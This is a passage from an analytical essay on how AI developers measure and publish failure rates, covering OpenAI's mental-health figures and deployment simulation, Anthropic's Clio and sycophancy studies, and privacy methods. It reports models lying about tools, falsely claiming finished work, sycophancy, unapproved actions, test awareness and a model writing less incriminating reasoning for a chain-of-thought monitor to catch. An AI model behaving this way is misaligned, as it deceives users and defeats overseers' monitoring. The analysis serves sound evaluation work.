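|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
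| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The automated test showed a larger improvement than production traffic in two of the three areas. The clinicians, who rated more than 1,800 responses to challenging conversations, found the smallest improvement in every area, even though they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If that reduction and the later 65% reduction applied to the same kind of failure, the October model would give about 74% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), but the clinicians found 39% fewer.

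Either harder conversations or stricter graders could explain much of the gap. OpenAI put the larger numbers in its subtitle, as Raicu noted, and the clinicians' results further down, but it did publish both.

### OpenAI's own cautions

OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures these rare conversations could greatly change the estimates. It also has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases, and when real cases are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. Some of the 560,000 people may therefore be novelists or worried relatives, while other people in real danger are missing from the count. OpenAI published neither the precision nor the recall of its detection system, so readers can't tell whether there are more false alarms or missed cases.

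The detection system also affects the failure rate. If it flags a conversation about a student's essay on suicide prevention, which ChatGPT will probably handle acceptably, the measured failure rate will drop slightly. A developer that widened its detection between two measurements could therefore report an improvement without changing the model. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but it did not say whether it used the same detection system for both months.

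Clinicians also disagreed about what counts as a bad answer. Their verdicts matched 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI described as "fair" reliability. These were difficult cases, and agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher. Still, when experts disagree on roughly a quarter of the answers, a single failure rate depends heavily on whose judgement the developer follows. It would help to report separate figures for answers that nearly all clinicians reject and answers on which they disagree.

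Finally, OpenAI cautioned that future measurements might not be comparable with these, because its definitions and methods would keep changing. That is reasonable for a first attempt, since the company shouldn't keep a poor definition just to make its figures comparable. Using the old and new methods together for a period would solve this problem, as it would for the factual-error tests.

### Calls for regular reports

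Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety lead, responded the next day in a New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He called for regular public reports on mental health risks, "perhaps quarterly", and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish other kinds of safety data. He considered OpenAI's release a small step and complained that it lacked historical comparisons to show whether things had improved.

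That complaint is fair for the shares of users, which OpenAI gave for only one period. It is less fair for bad answers, because OpenAI compared October with August, though that comparison spans only two months.

Quarterly figures for the share of users who show signs of distress would not be enough to tell whether ChatGPT was getting safer. The share could rise because ChatGPT had become better at helping suicidal people and more of them confided in it, or fall because distressed users had stopped turning to it. Adler's report would also need to include the failure rate, and preferably the number of conversations each figure is based on.

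Nguyen, Meyer and Levine, the former consumer-protection officials who wrote for Georgetown Law, asked why OpenAI had left out substance abuse and what standards it had based its definitions on. They also questioned how independent the clinicians were, since OpenAI had recruited them into its own network, and asked whether the company would publish the clinicians' evaluations. OpenAI had briefly explained that it started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with severe symptoms, and because its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. It gave no comparable reason for leaving out substance abuse.

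The former officials also objected that OpenAI had not committed to a schedule, and the company does not appear to have updated the shares of users since October. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published four months later, describes parental controls, a planned feature for alerting a trusted contact, and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. It repeats none of October's figures and gives no new ones. Without new measurements, outsiders cannot know whether the October shares still hold. If they still held in February, by which time ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users, about 630,000 people a week would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning.

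OpenAI did continue with offline tests. In October it promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard tests for future models, and the GPT-Live card later included an emotional-reliance test.

### What Anthropic published instead

In December 2025 Anthropic released its own results on suicide and self-harm. It gave absolute scores, but they came from offline tests. When a single message showed clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and the older Opus 4.1 97.2% of the time. In longer test conversations, Opus 4.5 scored 86% and Opus 4.1 scored 56%.

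Readers can calculate the relative improvement from these scores. In the longer conversations, failures fell from 44% to 14%, a reduction of 68%. That is close to OpenAI's 65%, but here readers can also see that the newer model still failed in about one in seven test scenarios.

Anthropic's release didn't report what share of users were affected or how often its models failed in production traffic. The company runs an automated check on Claude.ai conversations to decide when to show a banner with crisis resources, so it could probably have estimated how often such conversations occur. Companies may prefer to publish flattering material, as Adler warned, but Anthropic did publish one result that made its newest model look bad. When it gave Claude older conversations that might already have become sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, against 37% for the smaller Haiku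 4.5. Anthropic attributed this partly to training Opus 4.5 to push back less.

### Did publication hurt OpenAI?

OpenAI's release is a partial test of the objection that a company which publishes its failures takes on risks that its silent competitors avoid.

Press coverage was mixed. eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* (2025) and eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* led with the improvements. Other coverage was hostile. Windows Central's headline referred to a "staggering mental health crisis", and City AM's *ChatGPT* called the upgrade "an illusion of care". Platformer found the numbers disturbing but approved of OpenAI publishing them.

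Much of the alarm came from the shares of users, although these don't measure faults in the product. OpenAI would probably have had bad coverage even if it hadn't published them, because reporters found cases without a published rate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

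The lawsuits also began before OpenAI released its figures. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued the company in August 2025. More families sued in November, within two weeks of the figures' release, but their suits concerned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in 2024. A lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025) accused the company of designing the model to entangle users emotionally and releasing it without adequate safeguards.

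In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's 83-page *Complaint* (2026) never mentions the October figures. It relies on individual deaths and outside statistics, including the broadcasters' finding that 45% of AI assistants' news answers had problems. That figure covers four products and predates GPT-5, so OpenAI might have been able to respond with a published error rate for ChatGPT.

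Lawsuits did quote other admissions by OpenAI. The Florida complaint and Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private suit, both quote the company's statement that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida also quotes a warning in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes, to argue that the company had known of the danger for years.

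Plaintiffs have also used published test scores. According to PPC Land, the Raine suit cites OpenAI's GPT-5 system card for GPT-4o's self-harm scores, which were 100% in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in longer dialogues. This is the clearest support for the objection, since OpenAI published a measurement of its product's weakness and opposing lawyers used it within weeks.

But withholding failure rates carries legal risks too. Florida accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users about ChatGPT's dangers. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that eight more states sued in October 2026, accusing the company of not adequately disclosing known risks. An unpublished failure rate may still come out in court, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents once a case is under way.

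OpenAI did not update the figures, and Anthropic decided not to publish similar ones. Both companies may have feared the consequences, and about half of OpenAI's February update was about litigation. But OpenAI may also have been revising its method, and Anthropic may have preferred tests it could control. One release by one company, already facing lawsuits and bad press, is too little evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

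OpenAI never published an absolute failure rate for conversations about suicide, so its example also can't show what would happen to a company that did. Such a figure would probably be more useful to a plaintiff than the share of users in distress, and the Raine suit suggests that lawyers would cite it. Requiring every developer to disclose its rate would at least spread that risk. In its reply to the eight states, OpenAI asked for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

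## OpenAI's forecasts of failures per 100,000 turns

OpenAI gave no absolute failure rate with its October figures on users in distress. In 2026 it published such rates for about 20 kinds of failure, including harassment, invented facts and unsafe replies about self-harm. Many of these rates are forecasts of how often a new model will fail, which OpenAI makes before release and can check against real traffic afterwards. A developer that commits to a number in advance has less room to redefine a failure once it knows the result, provided it does check the forecast.

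### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI calls its method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set it out in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything that came before each message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
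3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Freeze the graders' instructions and count the replies that fail in each category. The share that fails is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Because the prompts come from ordinary use, the share of failures can be used to estimate the failure rate in real use, unlike a score on challenging prompts. The simulation is also hard for models to distinguish from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all conversations from standard tests.

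The new model writes only the final reply in a conversation that the old model conducted, so the simulation could miss problems that build up over many turns. In preliminary experiments, however, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. The simulation also can't estimate how often very rare failures occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages.

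Freezing the graders makes the comparison in step five fair, but it doesn't ensure that the rates are correct. If a grader catches only half of the true failures, the forecast and the measurement after release will both be half the true rate, so they will still match. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for its system cards, but they don't report the graders' recall or false-alarm rates. A false-alarm rate of just 0.01% would add ten failures per 100,000 turns, more than the measured rate for self-harm or extremism.

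### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering ChatGPT's Thinking models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern content that OpenAI's policies forbid, and most of the rest concern ways of misleading the user. Seven of the results, per 100,000 turns, show the range:

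| Failure | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most accurate forecast is in the first row, where the simulation predicted almost exactly that GPT-5.4 would misreport what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2. The largest error, in the last row, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast implied that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate.

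The self-harm row nearly supplies the figure missing from OpenAI's October release, but its denominator is turns on all subjects. OpenAI had estimated that 50 messages per 100,000 showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Dividing the row's 3.7 by 50 gives a failure rate of about 7% for replies to such messages, but this is a guess because the two figures come from different months, models and definitions, and false alarms could account for much of the 3.7.

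In OpenAI's most prominent result, deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate of a type of forbidden content would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). The 13 cases come from three successive releases and include only changes by a factor of at least 1.5. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed any of the prompts. The test therefore predicted no change, which Williams and colleagues counted as wrong. Without the extremism cases, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and challenging prompts in seven. Among the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and challenging prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

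Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their simulation would forecast failure rates more accurately than a much simpler method, which assumes that every rate stays the same as with the previous model. They scored each forecast by how likely it made the observed number of failures. Simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was not significantly better (*p* = 0.66).

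OpenAI's forecasts were more accurate than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most when it decides whether to release a model. However, nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. Selecting those categories afterwards also guarantees that the assumption of no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each one.

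OpenAI's summary reports that simulation succeeded with large changes and had a median error of a factor of 1.5, but it leaves out the overall comparison, in which simulation did not come out ahead. It also describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered without mentioning the complications that Williams and colleagues disclose. The team registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, weeks after people had started using the model but a day before the team looked at the outcomes.

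The first set of forecasts was not significantly more accurate than forecasts based on challenging prompts (*p* = 0.13). The advantage was barely significant in the final analysis (*p* = 0.047), but the team had corrected an error in that analysis after seeing the outcomes, so it declined to call the result confirmatory. It published the results from all three stages, including a second correction that made its method look worse. Outsiders could not otherwise have known how much the result depended on late changes.

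To find out why some forecasts missed, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. The simulated failure rates often differed from those in real use, which explained most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Changes in what users asked about mattered less. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the simulation and the software that runs ChatGPT. OpenAI has since fixed this difference. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If the fix worked, later forecasts should be considerably better, but confirming this will require further checks after release.

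### Whose conversations OpenAI counts

Williams and colleagues describe their sample as representative, but they excluded a good deal of traffic from it:

- ChatGPT Enterprise, which companies buy for their staff
- the API, through which other businesses build products on OpenAI's models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- Temporary Chats
- users who do not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models
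- OpenAI's own employees
- conversations with file attachments, which the software could not yet process

OpenAI also studied only the Thinking models, although ChatGPT's default has been an Instant model. For GPT-5.6, it left out conversations that combine text with other media and made forecasts only for Sol, the largest of the three models it was releasing.

Several of these exclusions follow from users' and customers' choices about their data, and an outside auditor would probably have to honour those choices too. But they limit which conversations the rates describe. People may well choose a temporary chat for the subjects they find most sensitive, and someone who wants a contract checked will usually attach it. A companion app built on the API could have a very different rate of emotional reliance from ChatGPT's. The published figures don't show whether including the missing traffic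 would raise or lower the rates. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates best represent the filtered traffic, and any published rate should come with the same caveat.

### Why 8.6 is not a sixfold improvement on 56

In April 2026, OpenAI forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 turns would violate its harassment policy. In July, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader comparing the two system cards would conclude that harassment had fallen by a factor of six in under three months.

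Almost none of that drop came from the model. For the July card, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 with its new pipeline, and it expected the two models to produce about the same amount of forbidden content overall. Only two categories changed significantly. Sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad replies about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. A test sensitive enough to detect those changes would easily have detected a sixfold fall in harassment. (OpenAI used a lenient threshold that lets through one false positive in every ten comparisons, so even these two changes are uncertain.)

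The mental health rate moved in the opposite direction, from the 5.2 bad replies per 100,000 turns that Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 to about 20 in the July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol. Changes in how OpenAI samples, simulates or grades conversations are a more plausible explanation for both shifts than ChatGPT becoming six times better at avoiding harassment and four times worse at handling delusions and mania. In the same card, OpenAI merged its hate and harassment categories for the challenging-prompt tests, but it did not say whether it also merged them for the forecasts. A merger would normally raise the rate, so it could not account for the fall in the harassment rate.

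The change of pipeline also prevented a check of April's forecasts. OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly compare them with GPT-5.5's real failure rates, and that it would prioritise making such checks possible in future cards. This weakens the method's main attraction, because step five requires the developer to run the same graders again. OpenAI had good reason to improve a pipeline it had called experimental and sometimes significantly biased. But it could have run both versions for one release, which is also the remedy for the factual-error tests. Without a rule requiring this overlap, a developer that upgrades its tools can avoid being proved wrong, even if it doesn't intend to.

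The July card gives one useful measure of how accurate the simulations are. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking. Given the earlier miss on that behaviour, this result would be more reassuring if the card also gave a count from real traffic.

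Both harassment forecasts cover what the model writes before OpenAI's other safeguards, such as classifiers that block unsafe text, take effect. OpenAI therefore expected lower rates in actual use. Rates before safeguards are useful for comparing models and for seeing how much harassing text the safeguards need to block. But a parent or a regulator can't learn from them how often users receive harassing replies, and the forecasts in these cards don't include that rate.

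Error rates measured on live traffic can be just as hard to compare over time. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive "1.6% of the time" in real production traffic. The figure came from A/B tests before release, using monitors that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI withheld such absolute live-traffic rates for sycophancy and distress, but even here "of the time" leaves the denominator unclear.

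Six months later, Williams and colleagues published separate rates for the same model in nine categories, including invented facts, false claims of finished work and concealed uncertainty. The rates add up to 0.96% of turns, which overstates the total if any turn falls into two categories. The December figure is at least 1.7 times as high. OpenAI had refined the categories in the meantime, and the traffic came from different weeks. Since both figures are for a model with the same name, a gap of this size between two different models would be weak evidence that one was more honest than the other.

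### From ChatGPT users to OpenAI's own engineers

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it again used deployment simulation, but on its employees' work with Codex. The safety and alignment sections of the card contain no forecast for ordinary ChatGPT conversations and no check of the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI had promised in July to prioritise such checks.

OpenAI improved its reporting in one respect by publishing the counts. It ran both models on 54,218 coding tasks and flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). Serious misbehaviour is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Readers can work out from these counts that chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Later that month, OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Sol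 on 50,319 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was almost the same as before, at 0.131%, whereas the harassment forecasts lacked this stability.

It is less certain that Astra behaves twice as well. The monitor detects misbehaviour largely from the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating reasoning. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags.

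Earlier cards do not provide a baseline for these rates, because OpenAI's severity levels shifted between cards and by September it was tracking 11 categories of misbehaviour, up from six. In April, OpenAI put serious misbehaviour at 0.01% for GPT-5.5, which would make it more than 13 times as common in GPT-5.6 Sol, but the real increase could be much smaller. OpenAI did find in July that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped more often than GPT-5.5 on the same tasks.

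OpenAI had published a recall figure for this internal monitor in April. The monitor graded 21 real transcripts ten times each and caught 97.6% of serious cases. The set is small, and OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts that the monitor has already marked as serious. If the 21 were drawn from those, the figure overstates the monitor's recall. Even so, readers know more about this monitor's accuracy than about that of the graders behind the ChatGPT forecasts.

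Failures in OpenAI's internal coding work can be severe, so they are worth forecasting. But OpenAI cautions that the results don't directly measure safety for outside users, because employees use the model differently. A parent or doctor therefore can't use a rate measured on OpenAI's engineers to judge ChatGPT.

### A rate needs a version and a date

All these rates are labelled with a model's name, but developers often change a system without renaming it. A September 2025 measurement of GPT-5's failure rate in difficult conversations about suicide would have been nearly three times too high a month later, according to OpenAI's estimate of the effect of its October update. OpenAI also notes in its cards that scores for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ slightly from the scores published at launch.

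*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders can connect a published safety evaluation to the model a company is running. It scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, using public documents and ordinary API access. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one evaluated. Seven of the companies also run a chatbot, and none discloses which dated version of the model the chatbot is using at a given time.

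OpenAI had the highest total score of the nine, but its GPT-5 card gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without specifying which of the dated versions in the API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, it tested. Anthropic came closest to closing this gap by naming a fixed version in its evaluations, although some of its results are the highest scores across several internal versions. DeepSeek customers could request "deepseek-chat" for 19 months, during which the company applied that name to ten documented releases in turn.

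One person did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence. Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose, not how often unannounced changes alter a failure rate, but their results do show that a reader usually couldn't find out. A company could also alter the failure rate without changing the model, by changing the hidden instructions it gives the model, the classifiers that block replies, or the rules that decide which model answers a question.

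Naming the version is technically feasible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents. A tester can use the hash to confirm later that the deployment hasn't changed. Outsiders could also look for changes by testing a system repeatedly, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read as forbidding it.

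For the typical failure category, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more from week to week within a single model's release than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may reflect changes to ChatGPT's hidden instructions, and some may reflect changes in what people were asking. A rate of 8.6 per 100,000 turns therefore needs to be reported with the dates of the traffic, as well as the model version, the safeguards in force and the grader used.

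## Anthropic's studies of Claude conversations and the privacy objection

A person or a program has to read real conversations to measure failures in real use. Anthropic built a tool that lets its researchers study Claude's users without seeing what any of them wrote. The company has since published absolute rates for some failures, but OpenAI did not publish them for sycophancy or distress. Anthropic's studies therefore help show how much privacy users lose when a developer measures and publishes such rates.

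### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the tool, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Clio takes a random sample of conversations and processes it in five steps:

1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations whose answers have similar meanings.
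3. Clio drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads some of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model audits the summaries and removes any that could identify a person or a small organisation.

To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, whereas guessing would match 5%. On a similar set about harmful topics, it matched 84%. To test privacy, they ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations. An AI auditor found identifying information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the answers from Clio's first step, but in none of the group summaries. The auditor had correctly classified 98% of a separate set of test examples.

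The accuracy tests covered what conversations were about, not whether Claude behaved well in them. Anthropic warned in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) against using Clio's groups to measure how common a harm is. If researchers ask Claude to criticise every conversation, it will find fault with each one, and it may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic recommends measuring prevalence with a classifier that has fixed categories.

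### The disempowerment study

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used such classifiers to calculate rates and used Clio's groups only to describe what was happening. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They define an interaction as disempowering if it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values.

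A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. It rated each of three kinds of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. In the table below, the first severe rate comes from Sharma and colleagues, and the other two come from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, an online summary of the study. The last column shows the moderate and severe conversations that the study grouped, as a share of the whole sample.

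| Potential for | Rated severe if | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms delusions or gives fabricated information | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | About 0.5% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | About 1 in 2,100 | About 0.5% |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 | About 0.9% |

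Of the three rates, the reality-distortion rate is the closest to a live-traffic error rate because it depends mostly on what Claude writes, while the other two depend heavily on what the user does. All three also depend on the mix of topics people discuss. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. If more programmers signed up, the overall rate would fall even if Claude didn't change.

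Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%, but none of actual value judgement distortion. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

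Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant and kept 110,233, or 7.35% of the sample. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated those. To check Opus's ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of potential and four for risk factors such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

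That is decent agreement, but the check is too small for rates this low. The 0.076% figure corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe, it would have produced about 1,100 false alarms. Even a perfect result on 50 conversations could not rule out a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Haiku also discarded 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The true rate could therefore be well below or somewhat above the published one, and Sharma and colleagues caution against reading their results as precise estimates.

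The researchers also acknowledge that they studied only one company's chatbot and looked at each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow a user over time. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether the cause was new models, different users, or a change in who gave feedback.

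The ratings are also a good argument for measuring production traffic. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A developer that relied on complaints would miss many of these failures because the people affected were pleased with the answers.

Sharma and colleagues published their grading prompts, the dates of the sample and the share of traffic each model handled (62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5). Another company could apply the same definitions to its own chatbot. Both companies would then be counting the same thing, though their rates would still reflect different users.

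### Sycophancy in personal advice

Anthropic published another set of live-traffic rates in spring 2026, in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It sampled a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. Of these, 37,657 were requests for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, according to a passage from the study that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

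A reader who wants advice about a marriage can learn something from the 25% figure, but the denominator matters here as well. The 9% amounts to about 3,400 conversations, or 0.5% of the 639,000. A company that wanted a smaller number could have published the 0.5% instead, but that would have been misleading because the study did not measure sycophancy in the conversations that weren't about guidance.

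Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. That result comes from a stress test in which the models continued real conversations where earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It doesn't mean that the 25% rate fell to 12.5% in ordinary use.

Anthropic's system cards also contain some figures from monitoring. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that one kind of misbehaviour, aimed at finishing the user's task, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This is an upper limit, so it can't show whether a later model has improved. Rates of 9 per 100,000 and 1 per 100,000 would both fall below it.

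### What a published total reveals

The privacy objection groups together three acts that affect users differently: analysing their conversations, publishing an aggregate figure, and letting outsiders check the result. Anthropic and OpenAI already analyse conversations for their own purposes, so keeping the figure secret would not spare their users that analysis.

Publishing an exact total can occasionally expose someone. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. Even if Anthropic withholds the "high" category because it is too small, a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Someone who already knew about the other 99 could then learn that the last person was highly frustrated.

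Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, prevents this by adding random noise that hides any one person's contribution. Take two samples, *A* and *B*, that differ only in one person's data. A method *M* of producing a published figure is differentially private, with privacy setting ε, if for every set of possible results *S*

Pr[*M*(*A*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*B*) ∈ *S*]

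With ε = 1, one person's data can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A lower ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

For a count of failures, the developer can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and sharply peaked at zero. If one user can change the count by at most *k*, the noise needs a standard deviation of √2 × *k*/ε. The table compares this with the sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from grading only a sample, for ε = 1:

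| Turns graded | Failures found | Maximum turns per user | Sampling error | Privacy noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 14 | 14.5 |
| 10 million | 900 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 33 |

The noise barely affects a count of nine if each user contributes one turn, but it overwhelms that count if one user may contribute ten. A developer can fix this by grading more traffic, because the count grows while the noise stays the same size. It can also keep only one turn per user, much as Anthropic did when it filtered for unique users. The resulting rate gives someone who sends one message a week as much weight as someone who talks to Claude all day, so the developer should disclose that choice.

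Repeated publication weakens the privacy guarantee. Four quarterly figures, each published with ε = 1, could have a combined ε of 4 for a user who appeared in every sample. Detailed breakdowns also require more noise. If a single turn could count as a failure in 20 categories, keeping ε at 1 for the whole set would raise the noise in each category to about 28. Developers can therefore protect a few headline rates with little loss of accuracy, but they need much larger samples to protect a long table of rare failures.

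Written summaries are harder to protect than counts because, as Tamkin and colleagues explain, formal guarantees such as differential privacy are difficult to apply to rich descriptions. Clio instead relies on a series of imperfect safeguards. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed that these can fail together. In tests on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations, an attacker who knew a few facts about a target and planted conversations in the sample could learn the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases.

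Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because the company reveals the sampling dates only after a study and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a huge amount of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They also found fewer vulnerable conversations when the sample was large. They didn't attack the live system, so the real risk remains uncertain. Their criticism is much less of a problem for error rates, because a differentially private count protects a user even from an attacker who wrote every other conversation in the sample.

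### Letting outsiders check

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of Claude's users. Each group wrote questions, and Clio answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only totals and summaries of groups of conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not stop them from publishing unflattering results.

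Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the material it was about to publish. They identified nobody, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit didn't consider attackers who plant conversations.

The pilot suggests a way to audit an error rate without handing over chat logs. An auditor could write its own definition of a failure, have the developer's system apply it to a random sample, and receive only the count. A large gap between the auditor's rate and the developer's would show that the developer's result depended heavily on its definition or grading instructions.

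But this would not show whether the AI grader was right. Anthropic found that badly worded questions produced misleading categories and that the errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. It removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions for this reason. The researchers had tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some that worked there failed on Claude's traffic. To measure a grader's false-alarm rate, somebody has to read conversations, and for rare failures they have to read thousands. The privacy objection is strongest here. A developer could limit the intrusion by having auditors read them on its premises with names removed, but strangers would still be reading private conversations.

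### Whose conversations stay out of reach

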